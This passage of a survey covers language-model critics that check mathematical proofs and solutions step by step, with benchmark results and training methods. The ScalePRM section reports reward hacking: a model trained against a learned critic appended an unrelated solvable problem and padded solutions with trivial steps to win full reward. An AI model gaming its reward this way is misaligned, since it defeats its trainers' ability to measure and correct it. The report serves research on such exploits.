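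Naming the exact step remained harder. gpt-oss-120b gave exactly the right verdict on 84.7% of solutions, or 90.4% if an answer one step away also counted. So when it detected an error but misplaced it, it was off by a single step about half the time. Some of these misses may be borderline cases rather than clear failures, since the annotators often disagreed about where a solution first went wrong.

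The newest scores come from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who ran every critic three times and averaged the results. The last column of the table is for PRMBench, a benchmark with artificial errors.

| Critic (October 2026) | ProcessBench, balanced F1 | PRMBench, first error correctly located (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6 |
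| Qwen3-4B, further trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, further trained to solve problems | 71.2 | 41.5 |

Small models have improved a lot. Qwen3-4B, an eighth the size of QwQ-32B-Preview, scored higher with one critique per solution than the larger model had with eight. But none of these models matched the 87.9 that o1-mini had scored almost two years earlier. The 2025 results show the same plateau among the best models. Over all 3,400 solutions, o1-mini's verdicts were exactly right about 85% of the time, and the best figure in Wu and colleagues' test was 84.7%.

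Claude Fable 5.1 is unlikely to be worse than o1-mini at checking school and competition mathematics. Different instructions may partly explain its lower score. Zheng and colleagues asked for the index of the first error, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked for a label on every step and an overall verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran through OpenAI's Codex coding tool, which adds its own instructions to the prompt, so its lower score may partly reflect the set-up. But scores in the mid-80s from several models in two separate studies suggest that critics are approaching the limit of what the labels can measure.

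The effect of training on PRM800K supports the same conclusion. The training raised Qwen3-4B's score on ProcessBench by almost 9 points, to within 2 points of the best Claude model, but added less than a point on PRMBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that PRM800K resembles ProcessBench both in its short solutions and in its treatment of missing justifications. Some of the improvement on ProcessBench therefore probably comes from familiarity with this kind of solution and with the annotators' standards. A difference of a few points between two strong critics on ProcessBench is no longer good evidence that one is better at finding mistakes.

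### Injected errors in PRMBench

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests critics on deliberately inserted errors. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of fault, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. One small category contains only correct solutions. The 6,216 cases average 13.4 steps, nearly twice the average in ProcessBench. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

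The main measure, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two ordinary F1 scores over steps, one for recognising sound steps and one for recognising flawed steps. Random guessing would score 50. In the results from 2025, people scored 83.8 and no model came close:

| Critic (2025) | Kind | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning-trained | 68.8 |
| o1-mini (394 cases only) | Reasoning-trained | 68.8 |
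| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step scorer | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (394 cases only) | Reasoning-trained | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Chat | 66.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning-trained | 63.6 |

Reasoning-trained models have a much smaller advantage here than on ProcessBench. o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 26 points to 2, and QwQ falls behind GPT-4o. Song and colleagues tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 cases to save money, so small differences involving either model are unreliable.

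The two Gemini models, both evaluated on the full set, also allow a comparison between a chat model and a reasoning model from the same family. The reasoning model scored 2.5 to 2.9 points higher, whether the prompt contained zero, one or two worked examples. The results in the table used two examples, which helped Gemini but not GPT-4o. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 68.1 and the Gemini reasoning model 67.8.

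The Gemini reasoning model was also more lenient than GPT-4o. It accepted 89.0% of sound steps and caught 49.8% of flawed ones, compared with 82.9% and 58.2% for GPT-4o. QwQ, however, was stricter on ProcessBench than the chat model it resembled most, so reasoning training evidently does not push every critic towards the same kind of mistake.

The design of PRMBench may account for some of the difference between the two benchmarks. Pandit and colleagues object that injected errors may not resemble the mistakes models make naturally. PRMBench also counts redundant and circular steps as faults, and these make up 1,516 of the cases, or about a quarter. A redundant step doesn't make a solution wrong, so a critic that checks only the mathematics would correctly accept it and still lose points. Much of o1-mini's small lead over GPT-4o also comes from this category, where o1-mini scored 64.6 and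 GPT-4o scored 59.7. On the group of faults that includes false statements and contradictions, the scores were 72.1 and 70.9.

The 2026 results measure the share of cases in which a critic locates the first error, so they can't be compared with the human score of 83.8. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had told critics to mark every step after the first error as wrong, and critics would have lost points on PRMScore for doing so. The four commercial models scored between 47.1% and 48.6%, and Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, scored 47.6%. The gap would probably be wider if PRMBench still measured differences in skill among strong critics. The redundant steps and the imperfect labels could explain part of this plateau, but probably not all of it, since even the best models failed on more than half of the cases.

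## How well reasoning critics check competition proofs

Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues released in October 2025, is a much harder test than ProcessBench. It consists mostly of proofs by some of the strongest models at the time.

The 80 problems come from ten recent competitions. Almost half are from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning-trained, each attempted every problem once, without web search or code. The team removed solutions with badly divided steps or garbled text, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Of these solutions, 78.5% are to open-ended problems, so a critic cannot judge them by comparing final answers.

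Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, marked the steps with the official solutions at hand. Marking a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. Under the benchmark's strict marking, which also penalised omitted cases, 780 steps (42%) were flawed. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely sound, and 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72.

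### Catching flawed steps

In the main test, the critic labels every step as correct or incorrect. Pandit and colleagues ran 29 critics and set the reasoning-trained models to their highest effort setting. The table shows a selection.

| Critic (October 2025) | Kind | Acceptance rate, steps | Catch rate, steps | Balanced F1, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning-trained | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
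| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning-trained | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 |
| o3 | Reasoning-trained | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Reasoning-trained | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning-trained | 90.3 | 47.6 | 62.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning-trained | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step scorer | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Chat | 96.8 | 15.3 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chat | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 |
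| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 |

The critics differ mainly in how many errors they catch. Catch rates in the table range from 10% to 79%, while acceptance rates all fall between 88% and 98%. GPT-5 caught more than five times as many flawed steps as GPT-4.1 and accepted only slightly fewer sound ones.

Reasoning training seems to matter more here than size. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning-trained model, scored 53.5, twice the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model with nine times as many parameters. But the test did not include a chat model and a reasoning model built from the same base, so it cannot isolate the effect of the training. Exceptions included the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which scored 47.6, and the step scorer UniversalPRM-7B, which scored 60.3, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4. The step scorers' percentages for whole solutions are consistent only with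 a smaller set of around 100 solutions, so comparisons with them are rough.

### Why weak critics accept almost everything

In Pandit and colleagues' ranking of critics by score, the catch rate fell almost to zero towards the bottom, while the acceptance rate rose to nearly 100%. Weak critics had both missed errors and rejected correct work on ProcessBench, but on Hard2Verify they mostly missed errors.

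The ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve very hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic may need a minimum level of that ability. A critic that can't follow an argument well enough to find a specific fault has little basis for objecting, especially when the proof is fluent and most of its steps are right. The team also read critiques by Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized reasoning-trained model, and found that it repeatedly accepted claims that were only partly justified.

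The marking rule probably makes the collapse look worse. Steps that depend on an earlier mistake count as flawed, even if their own logic is valid. A critic that misses the original mistake will tend to accept these steps, so one oversight can produce several misses. Scores for whole solutions avoid this problem, because a critic gets credit for a flawed solution if it flags any step. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 59% of flawed solutions, compared with 44% of flawed steps, and GPT-5 caught 94%, compared with 79%. GPT-4.1 improved only from 14% to 20%, so it accepted every step in four out of five flawed proofs.

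### Naming the first error

Critics did worse when they had to name the first flawed step. GPT-5 scored 69.7, o3 57.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and GPT-4.1 21.3. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had scored 58.0 on the same task in ProcessBench, scored 2.5 because it located only 2 of 158 errors. Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for random guessing, but a critic that also guessed the step would score about 10.

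The team also tried asking critics to label every step, taking the first "incorrect" label as the answer. This raised the scores of most strong critics and lowered those of several weak ones. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling each step makes a critic inspect it more closely, which helps only if the critic is capable enough.

Their figures can be used to check this explanation. They report the acceptance rate under the second instruction and the average of the acceptance and location rates, so the location rate is twice the average minus the acceptance rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is 2 × 66.11 − 80.95, or about 51.3. In each cell below, the first number is for the direct question and the second is for labels on every step.

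| Critic (October 2025) | Acceptance rate, solutions | Location rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6 → 85.7 | 62.7 → 67.7 | 69.7 → 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4 → 81.0 | 52.5 → 51.3 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| o3 | 73.8 → 90.5 | 46.8 → 45.6 | 57.3 → 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2 → 83.3 | 32.3 → 39.7 | 45.3 → 52.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1 → 97.6 | 30.4 → 20.3 | 45.2 → 33.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 → 97.6 | 12.0 → 6.3 | 21.3 → 11.9 |

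GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 located more errors when they labelled every step, but the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 rose only because they accepted more sound solutions. All six critics became more lenient towards sound solutions, which helped those that had been rejecting too many and hurt those that were already missing most errors. Closer inspection therefore explains only part of the effect. The acceptance rates are imprecise because there were only 42 sound solutions, so each one changes a rate by 2.4 percentage points.

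### Whole proofs and the choice of prompt

Human graders more often mark a proof as a whole than step by step. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on three collections of Olympiad-level proofs written by language models and graded by people. Where grades ran from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The critics were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss series and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series. None saw a reference solution or a marking scheme.

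The April 2026 study measures balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of the acceptance and catch rates, so its scores are not comparable with balanced F1 scores. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. Most of the gap between large and small models came from misses. The smaller models' miss rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while false-alarm rates differed by about one point. The smaller models also changed their verdicts more often when they judged the same proof three times.

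The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. The GIMO prompt, which calls for a strict check of each step in turn, reduced the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3%, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models' averages. Under this prompt, most models missed almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic working step by step may overlook parts of a proof that resolve an apparent problem elsewhere.

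The same strict prompt, GIMO, can help a lenient critic. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-30B-A3B on 204 competition proofs, most of them flawed (*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, 2025). With a general prompt adapted from ProcessBench, the critic accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With GIMO, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

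A second test suggests that GIMO mostly made the critic stricter, without making it much better at telling good solutions from bad. The team collected solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers, and half of the solutions reached the right answer. The critic accepted 75% of these right-answer solutions with the general prompt and 16% with GIMO. Among all the solutions it accepted, the share with a right answer rose only from 58% to 65%. Some of the extra rejections may have been justified, since flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer.

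Mahdavi and colleagues also found that a critic can do well on a proof collection without understanding the proofs. They tried a rule with no mathematical content on the Open Proof Corpus, a large set of human-graded proofs. The rule accepted a proof only if the problem didn't mention a triangle and the proof contained a row of dashes. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use dashes between sections. One of the collections that Naik and colleagues used may have a similar weakness, because most of its correct proofs came from Gemini.

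### Why stronger generators' errors are harder to catch

Hard2Verify is difficult partly because of the models that wrote its solutions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this effect by using 15 models, from 2-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-4o, as both generators and critics. The math part of the study used 2,347 problems with known final answers, from grade-school to competition level. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, and the critic had to accept or reject it without seeing the reference answer.

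A strong generator fails mainly on hard problems, so critics might miss its errors because the problems are hard rather than because the errors themselves are harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues therefore computed catch rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. On these problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other critics showed the same trend. In a separate analysis, catch rates did not vary consistently with problem difficulty, although critics accepted more of the correct solutions to easy problems.

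The proposed explanation is that weak generators make errors a critic can see without doing much mathematics. A weak model might find that x = 3 and then use x = 5 two lines later, and a critic can reject the solution for the contradiction alone. A strong model might overlook a case at the start and reason correctly from there, so the critic has to notice the missing case. The team used another language model to look for surface errors such as contradictions, and found fewer in the work of stronger generators.

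Most of these critics were chat models, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues report that the finding also holds for reasoning-trained ones. Hard2Verify shows a similar pattern, in that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each most easily caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were fully correct.

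A critic therefore becomes less useful as the generator improves. In one test, Zhou, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter solutions to moderately easy problems. Before filtering, Gemma2-27B's success rate was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B's. Among the solutions GPT-4o accepted, the gap was 2.5 points, because the filter removed more of the weaker model's errors.

### Results from 2026

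Newer critics catch more of the errors in Hard2Verify. In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the flawed steps when they pooled the objections from eight runs, though pooling also adds false alarms. Rewriting each proof as a set of self-contained claims before checking it reduced the number of wrongly flagged steps by 28% and left the share of flawed steps it found about the same.

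In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (October 2026), Nie, Ye and colleagues measured what share of flawed proofs a critic can reject if it may reject at most 5% of sound ones. Under this limit, one critique by gpt-oss-120b caught 54% of the flawed proofs in Hard2Verify, and a vote over 16 critiques caught 69%. The rate rose to 85% when the model first listed possible errors in different parts of the proof and then judged each one separately several times. On a set of research-level proofs, this method caught 58% of the flawed ones, compared with 36% for voting. Nie, Ye and colleagues chose their cut-offs using the test proofs themselves, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

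The same method, run on stronger commercial models, found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but correcting them did not change the papers' main conclusions. The method also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, an open problem in number theory for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed the error. These cases show that critics can find real errors in research papers, but they don't measure how often critics report errors that aren't there.

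University-level proofs remain difficult to check. In *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Their experts distinguished fatal errors from slips that a small correction would repair. The study scored each critic twice, once on its verdict alone and once on whether both its verdict and its reasons agreed with the experts'.

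| Critic (July 2026) | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Catch rate, with the right reasons | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1, with the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
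| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

GPT-5.5 gave reasons that did not match the experts' in about a quarter of its correct rejections. Scoring only the verdict gives these rejections full credit, although such a critique might lead an author to look for the wrong mistake.

All the critics in the table are reasoning-trained, but they make different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost every valid proof and more than 60% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was much stricter, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of the 95 false alarms they examined to penalties for harmless choices, such as conventional omissions or notation. Some of those objections might have counted as correct under the stricter marking of Hard2Verify. The proofs were harder than a random sample because the team had discarded those on which a smaller critic gave clear and consistent verdicts. That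 may help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy here works out to 71.5%, far below its average in the April study.

Awarding marks to a proof is even harder than accepting or rejecting it. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, October 2026) asked models to grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on the usual scale from 0 to 7. The team had inserted errors with known point deductions. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the difference between the grades, so the penalty for giving 7 is 4 if the proof deserves 5 and 49 if it deserves 0.

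Two human experts reached 0.76. With ordinary prompting, every model stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Several models graded too generously. With the full marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro's grades were 1.35 points too high on average. Ospanov and colleagues used only six problems and inserted the errors deliberately, so small differences between models mean little.

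### Checking proofs compared with writing them

Pandit and colleagues tested whether models check proofs better than they write them by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge its own Hard2Verify solutions. On nearly every problem, the model labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The team takes this as a hopeful sign that a critic may not need to be as capable as the best generators.

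However, the comparison favours checking. A model that approves every step it wrote gets the same score for checking as for writing. Its checking score is higher if it catches more flawed steps than it rejects sound ones, which even a weak checker can do. GPT-4.1 missed six out of seven flawed steps in Hard2Verify, yet it labelled 63% of all steps correctly, compared with the 58% it would have scored by approving every step. The finding is therefore weak evidence that models are reliable critics of their own proofs.

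Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models wrote and checked proofs, using 31 doctoral-level problems and 91 proofs. Models that wrote better proofs also caught more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). But the better writers also tended to reject more valid proofs, so the correlation between writing and the critics' balanced F1 was only 0.21. With 11 models, the weaker of these relationships could be due to chance.

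## Training reasoning models to check steps

Most of the reasoning-trained critics described so far worked from a prompt alone, using skills they had learned by solving problems. Since 2025, several teams have trained such models specifically to check solutions. These models, called generative step scorers, write out their reasoning before labeling each step. Older step scorers, which researchers call discriminative, return only a score for each step.

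### How prompted critics fail

Khalifa and colleagues began their April 2025 work on ThinkPRM by studying how reasoning models fail when they are prompted to check solutions but not trained to do so. They gave four open models the 2,000 OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH cases from ProcessBench and asked them to critique each step, then answer yes or no on the whole solution. The smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gave no usable verdict more than half the time. The 14-billion-parameter version gave none on 13% of the OlympiadBench cases and 19% of the Omni-MATH cases.

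Some of these outputs had a verdict in the wrong format, and others never reached one. In one critique, QwQ-32B-Preview misread the function in a simple algebra problem and then repeated the same objection endlessly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got stuck while checking a solution about a continued fraction. It correctly found an algebra error at step 6, which was enough to reject the solution, but then tried to calculate the fraction's value. Its algebra gave the correct value, √2, but its numerical estimate gave 1 + √2, and it went back and forth between the two without giving a verdict.

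Even a usable verdict could contradict the critique that preceded it. The same model called one step of a geometry solution "hand-wavy" and doubted others, but still approved the solution "with some reservations".

Changing a few words in the prompt could also move the models' F1 scores by 3 to 4 points, and changing the form of the question had a much larger effect. On the OlympiadBench cases, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.6 when it had to answer yes or no, 65.4 when it first had to look for the earliest wrong step, and 40.1 when it had to label every step.

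### The ThinkPRM recipe

Khalifa and colleagues dealt with these failures by fine-tuning the models on a small set of good critiques:

1. They took problems and solutions from PRM800K, whose steps already had human labels.
2. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote four critiques of each solution, with a verdict on every step.
3. They kept a critique only if every verdict was readable and matched the human label, and if the text was no longer than 4,096 tokens.
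4. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, roughly half of them for solutions with a right final answer. These contained about 8,000 step labels.
5. They fine-tuned each model on this set, which took 1.5 hours on one graphics processor for the 14-billion-parameter model.

If the cosine solution had been in the data, the filter would have kept a critique that accepted steps 0 and 1 and rejected step 2, and removed one that approved the false identity. The filter checks only the labels, so it would also have kept a critique that rejected step 2 for a bad reason.

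To get a score from the trained model, the team let it write its critique, added the question "Is the solution correct?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The table shows the results before and after training.

| Base model (April 2025) | F1, OlympiadBench | F1, Omni-MATH | Unusable outputs, OlympiadBench | Unusable outputs, Omni-MATH |
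|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 → 76.3 | 5.4 → 75.7 | 51.4% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 → 73.4 | 45.7 → 74.0 | 18.2% → 1.1% | 20.9% → 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 → 87.3 | 67.8 → 85.7 | 13.3% → 2.3% | 18.6% → 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 → 73.1 | 55.5 → 73.2 | 7.9% → 15.1% | 10.9% → 7.9% |

Much of the improvement in the three smaller models probably comes from finishing with a readable verdict. That can't be the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B-Preview gave more unusable outputs on OlympiadBench after training and still gained 22 points.

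These scores are not comparable with the balanced F1 scores in earlier sections. They measure only the verdict on the whole solution, so a critic got credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if it identified the wrong step. They also seem to use ordinary F1 with sound solutions as the positive class, because a coin toss would then score about 40 on OlympiadBench and 33 on Omni-MATH, close to the reported random baselines of 39.1 and 32.7.

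ThinkPRM-14B looks much weaker when it has to identify the first wrong step. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) list its average balanced F1 on ProcessBench as 59.1. That is less than 3 points above the 7-billion-parameter discriminative scorer that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K in 2024.

### ThinkPRM compared with 712,000 labels

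To compare ThinkPRM directly with a discriminative scorer, Khalifa and colleagues trained one from the same base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on all of PRM800K. The scorer learned from 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions, about 90 times as many labels as ThinkPRM. ThinkPRM still scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench, and on a small sample the gap grew when the team made ThinkPRM recheck its work.

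The team also tested both critics outside mathematics, the only subject they had trained on. The critic had to choose among many answers by another model, so these tests measured whether it could pick a right answer, not whether it could find a wrong step. ThinkPRM led by about 8 points, or about seven of 86 doctoral-level physics questions, and by 4.5 points, or about nine of 200 programming problems. Leads this small are suggestive at best. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a stronger discriminative scorer, also did poorly on the programming problems.

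The label counts understate what went into ThinkPRM's training. Its base model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, and ThinkPRM was then trained to imitate critiques written by QwQ-32B-Preview. The discriminative scorer started from the same base model but couldn't use that reasoning when judging a step. The comparison therefore shows that a model that can already reason needs few labels to become a usable critic, but not that 8,000 labels are enough to teach the task from scratch.

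Label quality still mattered. A looser filter, which kept a critique if its verdict on the last step matched the correctness of the final answer, produced 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 from the strict filter. But a 1.5-billion-parameter critic trained on the larger set was clearly worse at guiding another model's search for solutions than one trained on the smaller set. Training on all 65,000 strictly filtered critiques instead of 1,000 improved results in mathematics but somewhat reduced performance in other subjects.

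### Critiques that run code

ThinkPRM still needed human labels. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, a paper published at the AAAI conference, replaced them with labels from continuations and added a second check. Where the usual hard label needs only one successful continuation, GenPRM's labels depend on how much the step changes the chance of success:

P = (success rate after the step) / (success rate before the step)

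A step counts as correct if P, the success rate of continuations after the step divided by the rate before it, is at least 0.8. Suppose 80% of continuations from step 1 of the cosine solution reach the correct answer, n = 152, but only 12.5% do after the false identity in step 2. P is then about 0.16, so step 2 is labeled as flawed. Its hard label would be "correct" because some continuations still reach the answer. Labeling steps by P raised the 7-billion-parameter critic's balanced F1 on ProcessBench from 73.2 to 75.2.

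QwQ-32B, the finished version of QwQ-32B-Preview, then wrote an analysis of each step and a short Python program to test it. The team ran the program and gave the output back to the model, which sometimes corrected its first analysis. They dropped about half of the solutions because the continuation labels and a language model's judgements disagreed on at least one step, and fine-tuned on the remaining 23,000 examples.

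A scorer trained on the same data to answer yes or no without reasoning scored 60.0, against 75.2 for the version that reasons. Most of the benefit came from the written analysis. With eight critiques per solution, the full system scored 79.3 using analysis alone and 80.5 when it also ran code.

However, GenPRM does not settle whether special training is necessary. In the paper's results, QwQ-32B scored 83.7 with no training as a critic, while GenPRM-32B, the largest of the trained critics, scored 82.6 with eight votes. The trained critics had been trained to imitate QwQ-32B. The failures that Khalifa and colleagues documented may therefore be less of a problem in stronger reasoning models, and this kind of training is most useful for making a small model behave like a larger one.

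### Labels from repeated critiques

Continuation labels require a known final answer, which many problems lack. Rahman and colleagues avoided this in ScalePRM by having a model critique the same solution many times. They collected eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B wrote 16 independent critiques of each solution without seeing the answer. The majority verdict on a step became its label. The team then randomly picked one critique that agreed with the majority on every step and used it as a training example.

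For instance, if 11 of the 16 critiques rejected step 2 of the cosine solution, the label would be "flawed", and the five critiques that accepted it would be ineligible. Voting removes occasional errors this way, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the critiques share.

| Source of training labels (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the base) | Balanced F1, labels only | Balanced F1, with written reasons |
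|---|---|---|
| One critique | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One critique by a model that sees the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority of 16 critiques on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Labelling steps by majority vote across critiques did slightly better than showing the model the answer, by about 1 to 2.5 points. Even matching those labels would be useful, because voting doesn't require a known answer. The team suggests that seeing the answer biases the critique, so the model approves flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and rejects sound steps when it is wrong. The team also labelled 788 steps by hand. The majority labels agreed with theirs on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single critique.

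Writing out their reasoning improved GenPRM's critics on ProcessBench but not ScalePRM's. This is probably because GenPRM started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while ScalePRM started from a chat model.

ScalePRM's written reasons did help when the team used the critics to train another model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks when its reward came from the critic that wrote reasons, 44.1% with the label-only critic, and 43.9% with a reward based on checking its answers against known ones. A ProcessBench score therefore does not reliably predict how well a critic will work as a source of rewards.

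The experiment also supports DeepSeek's warning that models learn to exploit learned scorers. Without strict format rules, the model being trained began to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, which earned full marks from the critic. Rewards reached their maximum while accuracy fell almost to zero. When the reward included the share of correct steps, the model padded its solutions with trivial steps, lengthening one solution from 19 steps to 39.

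### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

Fine-tuning teaches a critic to imitate a fixed set of critiques, while reinforcement learning has the critic write its own and reinforces those that reach the right verdict. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue for reinforcement learning because they found that critics trained on a fixed set soon stop improving.

Xiong and colleagues trained a critic that judges one step at a time. It reasons about the step and then gives a verdict, which earns a reward of 1 if it matches a label derived from continuations of the solution after that step, and 0 otherwise. The training data must contain equal numbers of "correct" and "incorrect" labels. Under the simplest labelling rule, about 70% of one small model's steps counted as correct, so a critic could earn most of the reward by approving every step. In early experiments, training on unbalanced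 labels could make the critic degenerate. Xiong and colleagues report that the finished critic judged steps more accurately than critics trained by imitation.

Fan and colleagues used a simpler reward in September 2026. Their method, TIPS, has the critic write its reasoning, a label for each step and a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. The training set was 3,200 solutions, each marked only as right or wrong.

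Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of the cosine solution, and five reject it. The group formula used for DeepSeek-R1 gives those five an advantage of about +0.77 and the other three about −1.29. A critique that wrongly blames step 3 gets the same +0.77 as one that finds the error in step 2. Over many solutions, though, careful checking should reach the right verdict more often than guessing, so training should favour it.

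Fan and colleagues support this intuition with an inequality:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written reasoning Z carries about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model's internal state R contains before it starts writing. The first term on the right is the initial uncertainty about D, which is whether the solution is correct. The second is the binary entropy of the critic's error rate P_e, and the third is the uncertainty about D that would remain if the step labels were known. If the first term is 0.9 bits, the error rate is 10% (0.47 bits of entropy) and the third term is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must carry at least 0.33 additional bits about the step labels.

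This guarantee is weak because D has only two values, so the bound can never exceed one bit, while identifying one of eight equally likely steps takes three bits. The case for TIPS therefore depends on its measured results, which are strong. The balanced F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning-trained model, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. A chat model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, rose from 63.8 to 77.7. When the chat model had to give its labels without reasoning first, it started at 47.5 and gained less than a point.

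Some of the reasoning model's gain probably comes from learning how to check steps, as with ThinkPRM. Before training, ThinkPRM's model scored 52.1 on GSM8K, the easiest collection, and 59.4 on Omni-MATH, the hardest. A model held back by weak mathematics would have scored higher on the easier problems. Training also improved its GSM8K score the most, to 89.5.

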